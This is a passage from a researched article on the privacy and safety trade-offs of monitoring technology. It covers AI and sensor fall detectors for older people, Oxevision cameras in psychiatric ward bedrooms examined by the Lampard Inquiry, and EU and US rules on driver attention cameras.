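The estimate assumes that a sensor runs all day in one room, that every flagged clip triggers an alarm, and that the rest of the month resembles those 76 hours. With the laboratory error rate, the figure would have been about 41. The second conventional detector, which uses a simple rule about how far and how fast the body drops, would have raised about 717 alarms.

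Real falls are rare, as in the earlier example of the care service. If it takes 100,000 days of monitoring to record 100 falls, a typical person falls about once in 1,000 days. The better conventional detector would raise about 14,200 false alarms in those 1,000 days. For someone who falls ten times as often, it would still raise about 1,420 false alarms per fall.

Senecta's own method sends each clip to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google AI model that can interpret video. It raised no false alarms in the 76 hours, but the test was too short to rule out a rate as high as 1.2 a day, or 36 a month. It detected only four of nine acted falls in the camera's view, and none of 15 that ended out of sight. The model's instructions included a sentence saying not to count a person going out of view as a fall. Without that sentence, it detected all nine visible falls and 13 of the hidden ones, and still raised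 no false alarms in a sample of 73 ordinary clips. But it also flagged both occasions when someone lay down on the floor deliberately.

The experiment also tested what happens when the sensor records less. On the laboratory falls, the model's detection rate fell as the picture became coarser:

- 69% at 32 × 24 points
- 48% at 16 × 12 points
- 34% at 8 × 6 points

Collecting less detail clearly made detection worse in the bedroom. At 8 × 6 points instead of the camera's usual 160 × 120, Gemini caught none of the nine visible falls. It had no special training for the task, so the loss may be smaller for a detector trained on coarse pictures.

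Under an earlier set of instructions, the model detected 10 of the 15 hidden falls with sound and 5 without it, but it did slightly better on the visible falls without sound. A microphone in a bedroom also records conversations, so a system can collect a very intimate record without photographing anyone's face. Senecta's prototype stored thermal images and sound continuously on a server and sent clips to Google's cloud service.

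### What radar can reveal

Hu and colleagues say that radar ensures privacy because it captures no visual images, and *Research of Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Technologies* also says that radar "ensures privacy". The claim is reasonable if the worry is that someone will see a person naked, but much less convincing if the worry is that someone will learn how that person lives.

When a person moves a distance Δ*d* towards or away from a radar, the phase of the echo changes by 4πΔ*d*/λ, where λ is the wavelength. Fard and colleagues used a radar at about 61 GHz, with a wavelength of about 5 mm, so a movement of 1 mm shifts the phase by about 144 degrees. Breathing moves the chest by a few millimetres, so this kind of radar can in principle register each breath of someone who is otherwise still, even though it cannot separate two objects by distance alone if they are less than 30 cm apart.

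Sleep is easier to infer. A system that distinguishes lying on a sofa from lying on the floor already records when someone lies down, and a radar near the bed could show when they go to bed, how often they get up and when they stay in bed all day.

Visitors can appear in the data too. The radar that Taramasco and colleagues used gives each point it detects a position, a speed and a tracking number, so two people walking around a bedroom at midnight would usually produce two separate groups of points. Hu and colleagues count radar's ability to work through obstructions such as walls as an advantage, but it means a badly placed device might also pick up a neighbour who never agreed to monitoring.

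Taramasco and colleagues say that data from their sensors cannot be used to identify people. That may be true of a recording with no name or address attached. But when someone lives alone, the company knows whose movements it is recording because it knows where it installed the device.

Fard and colleagues tested only three postures, so their study does not measure how accurately a fall radar could infer breathing, sleep or visits. Physically, the signal can carry such information, and the designer decides how much of it the device keeps or sends. A radar that processes the echoes itself, sends only "person on the floor" and deletes the rest reveals little, while one that uploads the raw signal gives the company data it could use to track the resident's sleep.

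### What residents and carers chose

Mujirishvili, Fedosov and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Want to Become a Number*, let people try a camera system with selectable privacy filters. The participants were 13 people aged 65 to 87 and 16 staff of an assistive technology centre in Bologna, Italy, including therapists, psychologists and technicians. They watched themselves live on a large screen through four filters. The first two blurred or pixelated the body, the third replaced it with an avatar, and the fourth removed it from the picture. Participants then leaned over as if falling, and the system showed the unfiltered image.

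Both groups liked the avatar best. Older participants thought it hid their identity well because everyone on the screen looked the same, and they were more willing to share avatar video than video from the other filters. Blurring and pixelating came last. One 73-year-old woman said that "in the pixelated frame you can still see that it is me." These responses are a problem for designers who assume that blurring is the obvious compromise between safety and privacy.

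Many people ranked complete removal first because it hid the most, and about as many ranked it last because they could not tell from a picture that looked empty whether the system was working. Most staff still preferred it for bedrooms and bathrooms.

Nearly everyone wanted a helper to see the real image after a fall to judge the injury, and older participants accepted this in every main room. CORDIS's *Assisted living video technologies that prioritise privacy*, a summary of an EU research project, reports strong resistance to cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. These findings are compatible if people object mainly to being watched when nothing is wrong.

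The protection then ends whenever the detector reports a fall. If it raised false alarms as often as the better conventional detector in Junca and Junca's bedroom, it would unmask the resident about 14 times a day while she was safe. A system could reduce this harm by first asking aloud whether she was all right and showing the picture only if she asked for help or did not answer.

The filters also change only what a viewer sees, and the camera still records a normal picture. The software can miss part of the body when it applies the mask, so Mujirishvili and colleagues first replace the person with an image of the empty room and then draw the filter on top. Some staff pointed out that an avatar hides little from a relative or carer who already knows who lives there.

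Most older participants said the benefits outweighed their worries about privacy, which the staff had not expected. Many set conditions, such as being able to switch the system off. A technician suggested a sliding cover for the lens, because people can see for themselves that it is closed. An 87-year-old woman rejected the system and said she wanted more doctors instead of cameras.

These opinions come from sessions of 45 to 90 minutes with people the centre had recruited. Nobody lived with the cameras, so the study cannot show whether residents would get used to them or start switching them off. It also did not measure how many falls the system detected.

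### Alarms that people do not use

Many older people already have a simpler device, a button that calls for help and collects almost no data until someone presses it. However, Junca and Junca report that in the study of people over 90, call alarms were widely available but went unused in most falls. A button doesn't help if it is on the bedside table, or if the person who fell is unconscious or reluctant to bother anyone.

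An automatic wearable detects a fall without the person pressing a button, but people still have to wear it and keep it charged. Fard and colleagues note that some older people use such devices inconsistently or refuse them because they are cumbersome. Wall sensors don't have to be worn, but they cover only the rooms where they are installed.

The share of falls a device detects at home is its detection rate in tests multiplied by the share of falls that happen while it is on and in range. A hypothetical wearable that detects 90% of falls in tests, but is worn during only half of its owner's falls, detects 45% overall. A wall sensor that detects 60% in tests, and covers the rooms where 80% of falls happen, detects 48%. A sensor can therefore detect more falls at home than another that did better in the laboratory.

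Privacy protection could also improve safety by making monitoring acceptable to people who would otherwise refuse it. One woman in the Bologna study did not want an ordinary camera in her home but said that the filters made monitoring acceptable, at least in the kitchen and living room. Filters cannot address every reason for refusing, however. Older participants saw cost as the main obstacle, and one worried about stigma if visitors noticed the system.

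### Whether help comes sooner

These studies measure whether software recognises a fall, or whether people say they would accept a fall detector. None compares injuries, deaths or time on the floor between people with and without one. Even if a detector recognised every fall, how people respond after a fall is detected would still be untested.

A trial of how long people wait for help after a fall would be feasible. Suppose that 30% of falls lead to a wait of more than an hour without a detector, and that a detector halves this share. Researchers would need about 120 falls in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference, if each fall counts as independent. If each person falls on average once every 1,000 days, they would have to follow about 330 people in each group for a year, or fewer if they chose people who fall often.

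It would be much harder to show that fall detection reduces injuries. Only 5% to 10% of falls cause a fracture, according to *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, and an alarm that sounds after the impact cannot prevent one. A company therefore cannot keep a promise that fall detection alone will reduce broken hips. The benefit would have to come from avoiding the harm of a long lie, when a person remains on the floor for a long time after falling.

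## Cameras in psychiatric ward bedrooms

A psychiatric patient under a legal order to stay in hospital has much less choice about a camera in the bedroom than someone at home has about a fall detector, which they can usually unplug. The patient may also have an illness that makes being watched frightening.

Oxevision is an infrared-sensitive camera system for psychiatric ward bedrooms. LIO, formerly called Oxehealth, sells it to the NHS trusts that run England's public mental health hospitals. Half of these trusts have used it, according to Lampard Inquiry figures reported in Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. The Lampard Inquiry is a public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths of people under the care of Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023.

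### What the camera records

Oxevision measures pulse and breathing rate, detects whether someone is in the room, and can alert staff to unusual activity such as a long stay in the bathroom. A camera can estimate pulse from tiny changes in the light that skin reflects with each heartbeat, and breathing rate from chest movement.

The safety tasks need much less information than a video of the room provides. A nurse needs a reliable sign of breathing to know that a sleeping patient is alive. A patient who has had a sedative may also need a pulse check. A bathroom alert depends only on when the patient went in and whether they have come out. A picture does help a nurse judge whether an alert is real.

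At the inquiry, counsel asked Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy. She answered, "Possibly, yes." The system also keeps some footage. Staff at East London NHS Foundation Trust can request recordings for incident reviews and investigations, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026). Reviewing an incident is a different purpose from checking a pulse, so a trust has to separately justify keeping the footage. Lawyers for the patient-led campaign Stop Oxevision have asked the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, to investigate whether the system collects, processes and retains patients' data lawfully.

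### Checks through the door

Without a camera, staff walk round the ward to check on patients. In high-secure psychiatric hospitals, they mostly look through a window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*. A patient who collapses at a random moment would wait an average of 7.5 to 15 minutes for the next check, and a nurse at the window might not notice that someone in bed is ill.

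The checks can also do harm. According to the same evaluation, measuring vital signs in person at intervals is linked to insomnia, agitation, aggression and suicidal behaviour, and entering the room can be unsafe for staff. When Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust first planned to use Oxevision, it hoped the system would help patients sleep and improve their privacy. A nurse looking through the window every 15 minutes also intrudes on a patient's privacy, so the camera could in principle be more private, provided it replaced some of those visits.

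But trusts mostly present the camera as an addition to observations by staff. North East London NHS Foundation Trust told its staff that Oxevision was a "safety net" between the required observations, which had to continue as before. Under this policy, patients have a camera in the bedroom and staff still look in through the window.

### Whether the cameras reduce harm

Cozens told the inquiry that Oxevision had helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents in which patients could otherwise have come to serious harm. Cozens also said it had played a critical role in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward. The figure of 1,774 suggests that staff use the alerts, but it doesn't measure the system's effect on safety, because ordinary checks might have caught many of the same incidents.

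Researchers usually look for an effect by counting falls, assaults or self-harm on a ward before and after the cameras arrive. The Lampard Inquiry asked two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to appraise 45 papers on Oxevision. In their evidence (Lampard Inquiry, 2026), they explained that before-and-after studies are easy to run and understand but usually give weaker results than studies with a comparison group over the same period.

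Suppose two wards count incidents of self-harm for six months before and six months after one of them installs cameras.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward with cameras | 60 | 42 | −30% |
| Ward without cameras | 50 | 40 | −20% |

A study of the first ward alone would report a 30% reduction in incidents. If that ward had followed the trend on the other one, it would have had 48 incidents. It had 42, so by this comparison the cameras reduced incidents by six, or 12.5%.

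Even that could easily be due to chance. If every incident were independent, these counts would be compatible with anything from a halving of self-harm to a rise of about 55%. The uncertainty is larger than that because one very ill patient can account for many incidents, and that patient's discharge would lower the count and make the cameras appear effective.

Donnelly said that researchers should therefore compare several wards of each kind. They could also install the system in some wards earlier than in others, so that every ward eventually receives it. Choosing the order at random would make this a fair test of the cameras, and a trust that is installing them in stages anyway could do it at little extra cost.

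NHS England, which oversees the health service, requested an independent review of research on surveillance technology in inpatient and acute mental health care. The review, *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the evidence did not support using the technology to improve safety or the quality of care, or to reduce costs. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) links to a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found no statistically significant association between Oxevision and four of five measures of patient safety.

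Neither result proves that the cameras are useless, but it is for the trust to show that filming patients in their bedrooms is necessary.

Interviews can reveal harms that incident counts miss. In the high-secure hospital evaluation, a qualitative study of staff and patients, some patients described paranoia and anxiety. Porter and Edwards criticised the study in *Surveillance is not safety*. Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"* that they had reported those experiences and that patients had helped to shape the study. A study of this kind can show that some people find the cameras distressing, but not how many do or whether the cameras prevent injuries.

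### Alerts that nobody answered

Elise Sebastian, who was 16, died in April 2021 after staff found her unresponsive in her bedroom at a unit in Colchester, Essex. She was supposed to have one-to-one care, but an inquest heard that she was alone for 28 minutes and that the Oxevision alerts for her room were on mute, according to Patient Safety Learning's (2025) summary of a BBC report. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* reports that witnesses at the Essex deaths inquiry also described staff muting alerts or turning down the volume on wards.

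It is easy to see why staff might do this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 patients each use the bathroom six times a day and that one visit in four exceeds the time limit for an alert. The ward would get 30 alerts a day, or about 900 a month, and in most months perhaps one, if any, would be an emergency. A timer cannot distinguish a long shower from a collapse. Lengthening the limit would reduce false alarms but delay help in a real emergency. Any alert that depends on an ordinary activity lasting too long has this problem.

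Campaigners' most serious charge is that staff rely on the screen and visit patients less. This could make a ward more dangerous than it was without cameras. For example, if regular checks discover 60% of emergencies in time and camera alerts lead staff to half of the rest, the two together catch 80%. If staff then visit less and their checks discover only 30%, the total drops to 65%. If the alerts are also muted, it drops to 30%, half the figure without cameras.

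Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust ran the unit where Elise died. At the inquiry in October 2025, the trust accepted that staff might have misused Oxevision and could rely on it too much, according to the National Survivor User Network (NSUN), a user-led mental health organisation. The inquiry also heard that, over two years, five patients whom the trust was monitoring with Oxevision died by suicide or unexpectedly. Without the number of patients monitored and the death rate among similar patients elsewhere, that count doesn't show whether the cameras raised or lowered the risk. The account of Elise's death is more useful for understanding how the system fails, because it identifies the step that failed.

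Sophie Alderman, who was 27, died by suicide in August 2022 in an Essex hospital where Oxevision was monitoring her. Her illness had made her uncomfortable with cameras and afraid of being spied on. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the inquiry that the monitoring was unsafe and had contributed to Sophie's paranoia. Smith said there was no clear record that Sophie had understood the camera or consented to it.

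### Consent under detention

Distress from the camera can change patients' behaviour in ways that matter for safety. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* reports that some patients chose to sleep in the bathroom or corridor instead of in their rooms. Sears (2026), in *Patients Warn That Mental Health Surveillance Could Undermine Care*, describes research in which patients and nurses feared that video monitoring would damage trust and replace human care. A patient who no longer trusts the staff may not tell them about suicidal thoughts, which a camera cannot detect.

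Consent would answer part of the objection, but it is hard to obtain properly on a locked ward. Detained patients do not automatically lack mental capacity, the legal term for being able to make a particular decision, and many can understand what a camera does and decide whether they want it. But they depend on the people asking, so someone who hopes for leave or an early discharge may agree to seem cooperative.

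NHS England published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* in February 2025. Under these principles, staff should always seek consent from patients who have capacity, explain how the hospital will use and store their data, and record how they can withdraw. A trust must never apply a technology to every patient on a ward as a "blanket approach".

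For a patient who lacks capacity, staff should seek consent from someone with legal authority to give it, such as a parent or the holder of a lasting power of attorney. If no one has that authority, staff must follow the best-interests process in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, involving family, carers or an advocate as appropriate. If the patient regains capacity, which can happen within days, staff must ask them directly before continuing.

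Under the principles, trusts should also not use technology specifically to reduce the time staff spend with patients, or to make up for low staffing. Cozens said that Oxevision frees staff from paperwork. Under the principles, that counts in its favour only if staff spend the saved time with patients, and trusts should test whether they do. A trust that wants to buy a system with little good evidence behind it should run a trial and have it independently evaluated before a full rollout.

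NSUN called the document "vague and disappointing" because it urges trusts to act lawfully and ethically without obliging them to. The charity Rethink Mental Illness was more moderate. Its *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), updated after the principles came out, called for trusts to pause Oxevision until they could show that they were following the principles.

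### What trusts have done since

Trusts have reached very different conclusions about the same product. The table uses the inquiry's summary of trust evidence and, for Essex, Stop Oxevision's account of the July 2026 hearings. Seclusion means isolating a patient in a locked room, usually because they may harm others. A section 136 suite is a place where police can bring someone in a mental health crisis for assessment.

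| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Essex Partnership | Inpatient wards | Off until the patient gives informed consent |
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and section 136 suites, after removal from most wards | On by default |
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards | Off until the patient agrees, but staff can override a patient who lacks capacity |
| East London | Seclusion areas only, across 13 wards | No standard process for asking |
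| South London and Maudsley | Nowhere since 2022 | Did not seek consent when in use |

North East London's reversal shows that a system can pass a safety assessment without good evidence that it makes patients safer. In June 2021, the trust's safety report rated as acceptable the risk that staff might not act on information that a patient was in danger. It found "no high-level risks" and recommended going ahead. By 2024 the trust had put cameras in the bedrooms of many more wards. A review in July 2025 found too little evidence that the system was achieving its aims, and little evidence that patients' consent was informed and free from coercion. It recommended removing the cameras from all bedrooms.

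Oxford Health, by contrast, went on to install the system on more wards after reporting generally positive feedback from staff and patients. It did so even though its benefits analysis was limited in scope and the loss of clinical computer systems had made it hard to report outcomes.

Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust (2025) disclosed in reply to a freedom of information request that it had tried Oxevision on one ward for eight weeks and had stopped using it by May 2025. An eight-week trial on one ward might expose technical faults, but it would be far too short to detect a change in rare injuries.

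The Essex trust changed its policy after a patient complained. In March 2026, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman ordered the trust to compensate a woman known as Miss B for failings in how it had used Oxevision in her care. The trust considered pausing the system, but kept it and made it opt-in. A 2025 review had given only "limited assurance" about how the trust obtained consent.

East London argues that asking every patient in seclusion could delay monitoring and further upset someone who is already very distressed. This is a fair reason to avoid a long discussion during an emergency, but a weaker one for having no standard process. A patient may calm down while still in seclusion, and the NHS England principles require staff to reassess capacity when a patient's condition changes.

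The Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals in England, has published guidance for its inspectors titled *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*. In it, the Commission acknowledges that some people with experience of the technology regard it as unjustifiable surveillance.

The inquiry held further hearings from 5 to 20 October 2026 to consider interim recommendations. Lawyers for more than 70 bereaved families asked the inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision, and lawyers for other families wanted the system removed from bedrooms and wards altogether. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, said the evidence on monitoring would matter to mental health units across the country, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026).

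### Vital signs without a picture

The strongest remaining case for Oxevision is its use in seclusion, where entering the room can be dangerous and a patient may be physically ill. East London uses it there mainly for spot checks of pulse and breathing. South London and Maudsley used it to check the vital signs of a woman in isolation, to reduce the risk to staff. For these checks, a nurse needs the patient's pulse and breathing rates and some reason to trust the readings.

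Hiding the picture from staff would be simple, but, as with the avatar filters for home cameras, the camera would still film the patient. To protect privacy further, a trust would have to delete the images as soon as the software had calculated the numbers from them, or try radar instead of a camera.

In January 2026, North East London considered its options for monitoring vital signs in seclusion rooms and section 136 suites, and decided to keep Oxevision there with stronger oversight. The evidence from the four trusts in the inquiry's summary includes no trial comparing the camera with a sensor that takes no pictures, or with the same camera with its video hidden from staff.

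Researchers could run such a trial much more easily than a study of deaths, because every check produces a result. They could compare each sensor's reading with a nurse's count. The dangerous error would be to report normal breathing when a patient's breathing was abnormal, and ruling that out would take a lot of data. If a sensor made no such error in 500 independent checks on patients with abnormal breathing, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one missed case in 167. Abnormal breathing is uncommon on most wards, so researchers would probably have to collect many of those readings in general hospitals, from patients already attached to conventional monitors.

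## Cameras that check whether drivers are paying attention

Many new cars can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this partial automation. The software may fail to recognise a fire engine parked across the lane, in which case it cannot warn the driver. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 m in five seconds, so only a driver who is already looking ahead can brake in time.

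To keep a partly automated car safe, a monitor has to check whether the driver is watching the road and able to take control, but it doesn't need to identify the driver or keep a recording. In an ordinary car, the same check can catch a driver who is nodding off or reading a phone. In more highly automated cars, the driver may look away but must be able to take over. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) therefore requires all automated cars except fully automated ones to monitor whether the driver is available.

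### Hands, steering and eyes

The simplest monitor is a torque sensor in the steering column, which measures how hard the driver twists the wheel. Its signal reveals almost nothing private, but it detects hands on the wheel rather than attention. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, and an attentive driver whose hand rests lightly on the wheel may get a warning. A weight hung on the wheel can also fool the sensor. In 2018, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered a company to stop selling one such weight, the "Autopilot Buddy".

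Other systems monitor how the car moves for signs of drowsiness. Sleepy drivers make fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and they wander more within the lane. According to *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, a review by the British transport research company TRL, Volvo's Driver Alert was the first such system in a production car. Its forward-facing camera tracked the car's position in its lane, so it filmed the road and not the driver.

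This method is less useful in towns, where drivers change direction constantly. It also depends on a person steering, because once the car steers itself, its position in the lane is poor evidence of whether the driver is awake.

An infrared camera observes the driver. Small lamps light the face with infrared, which the driver cannot see, so the camera also works at night. Software locates the eyes and estimates where the driver is looking from the angle of the head and the position of the pupils. To detect drowsiness, it can calculate PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids are mostly closed. Someone whose eyes are closed for nine seconds in a minute has a PERCLOS of 15%.

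The camera can lose track of the driver's eyes behind dark glasses or in strong sunlight. Software that follows only the head will miss a driver who glances down without moving their head. Even accurate eye tracking cannot show whether a driver staring at the road is thinking about something else. The camera also captures far more than the task requires, including the driver's face and expressions and, with a wide lens, the passengers.

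### How drivers respond to warnings

Cameras detected inattention much sooner than steering-wheel sensors in tests that the American Automobile Association published in 2022. When a driver took both hands off the wheel and looked down, the camera systems warned the driver about 50 seconds earlier on average. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 km in that time. The association tested only four car models, so the gap partly reflects how each manufacturer set its warnings.

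The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied how drivers adapt to attention warnings. For the study, published in 2024, it lent a Tesla to 14 people who had never used Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. Over a month, they drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. At the time of about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect.

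Drivers usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel. Over the month, warnings that escalated beyond the first reminder became 64% less frequent. This is not good evidence that drivers were paying more attention, because first reminders became more frequent and drivers had learned to silence them, which they could do without putting down a phone. The study had 14 drivers and no group using a different type of warning, so it cannot show how well a camera would have changed their behaviour.

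A camera does not guarantee good monitoring. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, several of which had cameras. It rated 11 poor and only one, from Lexus, acceptable. Some systems kept working when the camera could not see the driver's face. The ratings measure how well the safeguards are designed, not whether cars with better ones crash less.

### Tesla's Autopilot before and after the recall

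NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot shows how poorly a torque sensor can measure attention. By June 2022, the regulator had examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency vehicles or other vehicles at the scene of an earlier incident. It had detailed data on 11 of them, and none of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars had detected hands on the wheel. In nine of the crashes, the car gave no attention warning until the last minute, if it gave one at all.

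NHTSA then reviewed 956 reported crashes and closed the investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 109 crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of these it was visible for at least five seconds. The agency also found 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla's monitoring was too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely, which left a "critical safety gap".

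These figures show that a driver can satisfy the monitor without watching the road. They include only crashes, so they do not establish that Autopilot causes more crashes per mile than ordinary driving.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to install a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings could lose access to Autopilot's steering. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It cited 20 crashes in updated cars, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse part of it. The crash count alone is not enough to determine whether the update helped, which would require comparing crashes per mile before and after it.

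Tesla began using its cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021. In 2024, it made the camera the main check in its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with the steering wheel as a fallback when the camera could not see the driver's eyes. In December 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that a new version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic, in which case the camera's ability to detect a phone would not protect anyone.

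### The European closed-loop rule

The European Union requires every new car to warn drivers who are drowsy or distracted, and limits what the car may do with the data. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) on drowsiness and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) on distraction. Seeing Machines, which makes driver cameras, and Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU law, give the dates when the requirements took effect for all new vehicles.

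| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| New vehicle types | From 6 July 2022 | From 7 July 2024 |
| All new vehicles | From July 2024 | From 7 July 2026 |
| Main signal | Steering or position in the lane | Direction of gaze |
| Starts working | Above 70 km/h | Above 20 km/h |
| Must warn when | The driver reaches level 8 of 9 on a sleepiness scale | The driver looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more |
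| What the driver can turn off until the next start | The warnings | The warnings or the whole system, depending on the car |

Level 8 means the driver is sleepy and making some effort to stay awake. The distraction rule does not require a camera, but manufacturers have few other ways to track a driver's gaze.

Article 6(3) of the 2019 regulation bars both systems from continuously recording or keeping any data beyond what they need within a "closed-loop system". In effect, the car must capture the data, analyse it and warn the driver without sending the data anywhere else. Manufacturers may never make the data available to third parties, and it "shall be immediately deleted after processing".

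The system must still store some data briefly, because timing a 3.5-second glance requires a record of where the driver was looking 3.5 seconds ago. A drowsiness monitor may also need to learn how a driver normally steers, and the official test allows up to 30 minutes for this before results count. The regulation requires deletion after processing but does not specify how long processing may last.

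The two acts also stop these systems from identifying people. The drowsiness rule requires the system to work without biometric information, including facial recognition. The European Commission's *Annexes* (2023) to the distraction rule allow the system to use camera images, but not to work out who the driver is.

These limits apply to the two warning systems, not to every use of a cabin camera. A manufacturer that wanted the same camera to recognise the driver and adjust the seat, for example, would have to justify that use under the GDPR. The distraction warning may also switch off during partly automated driving if the car has another suitable way to monitor the driver. The strict deletion rule does not expressly cover that other monitor.

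Poultney's *All new cars in the EU now require a camera* (2026) treated the duty as a threat to privacy when it reached all new cars in July 2026. n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reported that even data protection advocates were satisfied, but that the beeping annoyed people testing the cars. The rules may also spread beyond Europe. In March 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards considered proposals based on both EU acts, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) and *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

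### What a car must do to pass

The European safety standard is much less demanding than the privacy rule. A drowsiness monitor can pass with an average detection rate just above 40%, or 35% if the manufacturer tests it on an open road. The Commission chose a level it considered attainable because the technology was relatively immature and measured drowsiness only indirectly.

The test can also include as few as ten people, with one drowsy episode each. A monitor that detects only 25% of episodes on average would have about a 22% chance of catching at least four of the ten, which is enough to pass on an open road.

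The Commission says fatigue plays a part in 10% to 25% of road crashes in the EU. If a monitor detects 40% of drowsy drivers and they all stop safely when warned, it could prevent at most 4% to 10% of crashes. The real benefit would be smaller, because some drivers will ignore the warning and some of these crashes have other causes too.

There is no maximum false alarm rate. Manufacturers must try to minimise errors, but the pass mark for drowsiness is based only on the share of drowsy episodes that the monitor detects. A monitor could therefore pass while often warning people who are wide awake, which gives them a good reason to turn the warnings off.

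The distraction rule covers only long looks downwards, roughly 30 degrees or more below eye level. It excludes the windscreen and windows and a margin of 10 degrees around them, so a driver reading a phone held up against the windscreen may get no warning. At 130 km/h, a driver can look down for 3.5 seconds before a warning is due, and the car travels 126 m in that time. Just below 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds, in which the car travels about 83 m.

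Another gap is that the official test checks only single, unbroken looks away from the road, not repeated glances. The manufacturer decides how long the driver must look up before the timer restarts. A driver who repeatedly looks down for three seconds and up for one could spend three quarters of the time looking down without triggering a warning.

In the official spot check, one test driver looks at up to 14 places inside the car, such as a knee, the gear lever and the infotainment screen, at two ranges of speed. By default, this driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard. The car fails only if it misses the same place three times in a row. If misses were random, a system that missed 30% of long glances would still pass all 28 checks about 46% of the time. The manufacturer must also submit its own tests on a representative range of drivers, so the quality of that evidence matters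 more than the spot check.

### What immediate deletion costs

Deleting the images does not weaken the live warning, because the software needs each image only long enough to measure the driver's gaze or eyelids, and it can do that inside the car. But deleting them makes it harder to find out later why a car crashed or whether the monitor works.

European crash investigators have another source, the event data recorder, which the European Union also requires. It stores data from shortly before, during and just after a collision, including speed, braking and the state of the car's safety systems, but nothing that identifies the car or its owner. National authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis. The recorder might show that the distraction warning was active and did not sound, but not whether the driver was looking at the road or whether the camera had failed to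 detect a phone.

This loss matters because the police often cannot tell that a driver was tired or distracted. TRL reports that British police recorded fatigue as a factor in 3.3% of fatal collisions and distraction in 6.4%, and says both figures are almost certainly too low. A few seconds of gaze data from before each crash would give a much better estimate. Without that data, researchers will find it hard to measure how many crashes the warnings prevent.

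Manufacturers also lose the images they most need to improve their software, those of distracted drivers the monitor missed. A regulator that suspects a monitor works badly for people with certain glasses or eye shapes cannot check past recordings from ordinary cars.

Much of this information could come from volunteers instead. Suppose that 1,000 drivers let a manufacturer keep their cabin video, and each drives 12,000 km a year. A fault that occurs once every 100,000 km would appear about 120 times a year in their recordings. One that occurs once every 10 million km would appear about once, too rarely to study. Volunteers' recordings can therefore reveal common faults without anyone recording every driver, but may miss very rare ones. Volunteers may also drive more carefully than usual because they are being filmed.

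Keeping more data would not necessarily give investigators complete information. NHTSA's work on Autopilot relied heavily on data Tesla received from its cars, but the agency found that Tesla mostly received data about crashes in which airbags or similar devices had gone off. It noted that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to police.

### Cars that send recordings to the manufacturer

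Tesla can receive some of the data that the European rule withholds. By default, images from the cabin camera stay in the car. If the owner agrees to share data, Tesla can receive short clips after a serious event such as a crash and use them to improve its software. Some employers of lorry drivers also receive video from the cab.

In April 2023, Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Former employees described videos of crashes and road rage, and one of a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had told customers that camera recordings were anonymous and not linked to them or their cars, but several former employees said the software they used could show where a recording was made.

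The videos in the report illustrate the copy problem that Trask and colleagues describe. Customers had agreed to share recordings so that Tesla could improve its cars, and employees used some of them for entertainment. A car that deletes its images and sends nothing avoids this risk. The videos came mainly from outward-facing cameras, so they are not evidence that staff shared footage of drivers.

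### The American dispute over drunk drivers

In 2021, the US Congress ordered NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The rule was due by November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. The technology must be passive, so the driver does not have to do anything such as blow into a tube. It may measure alcohol, detect impairment from how the person drives, or do both.

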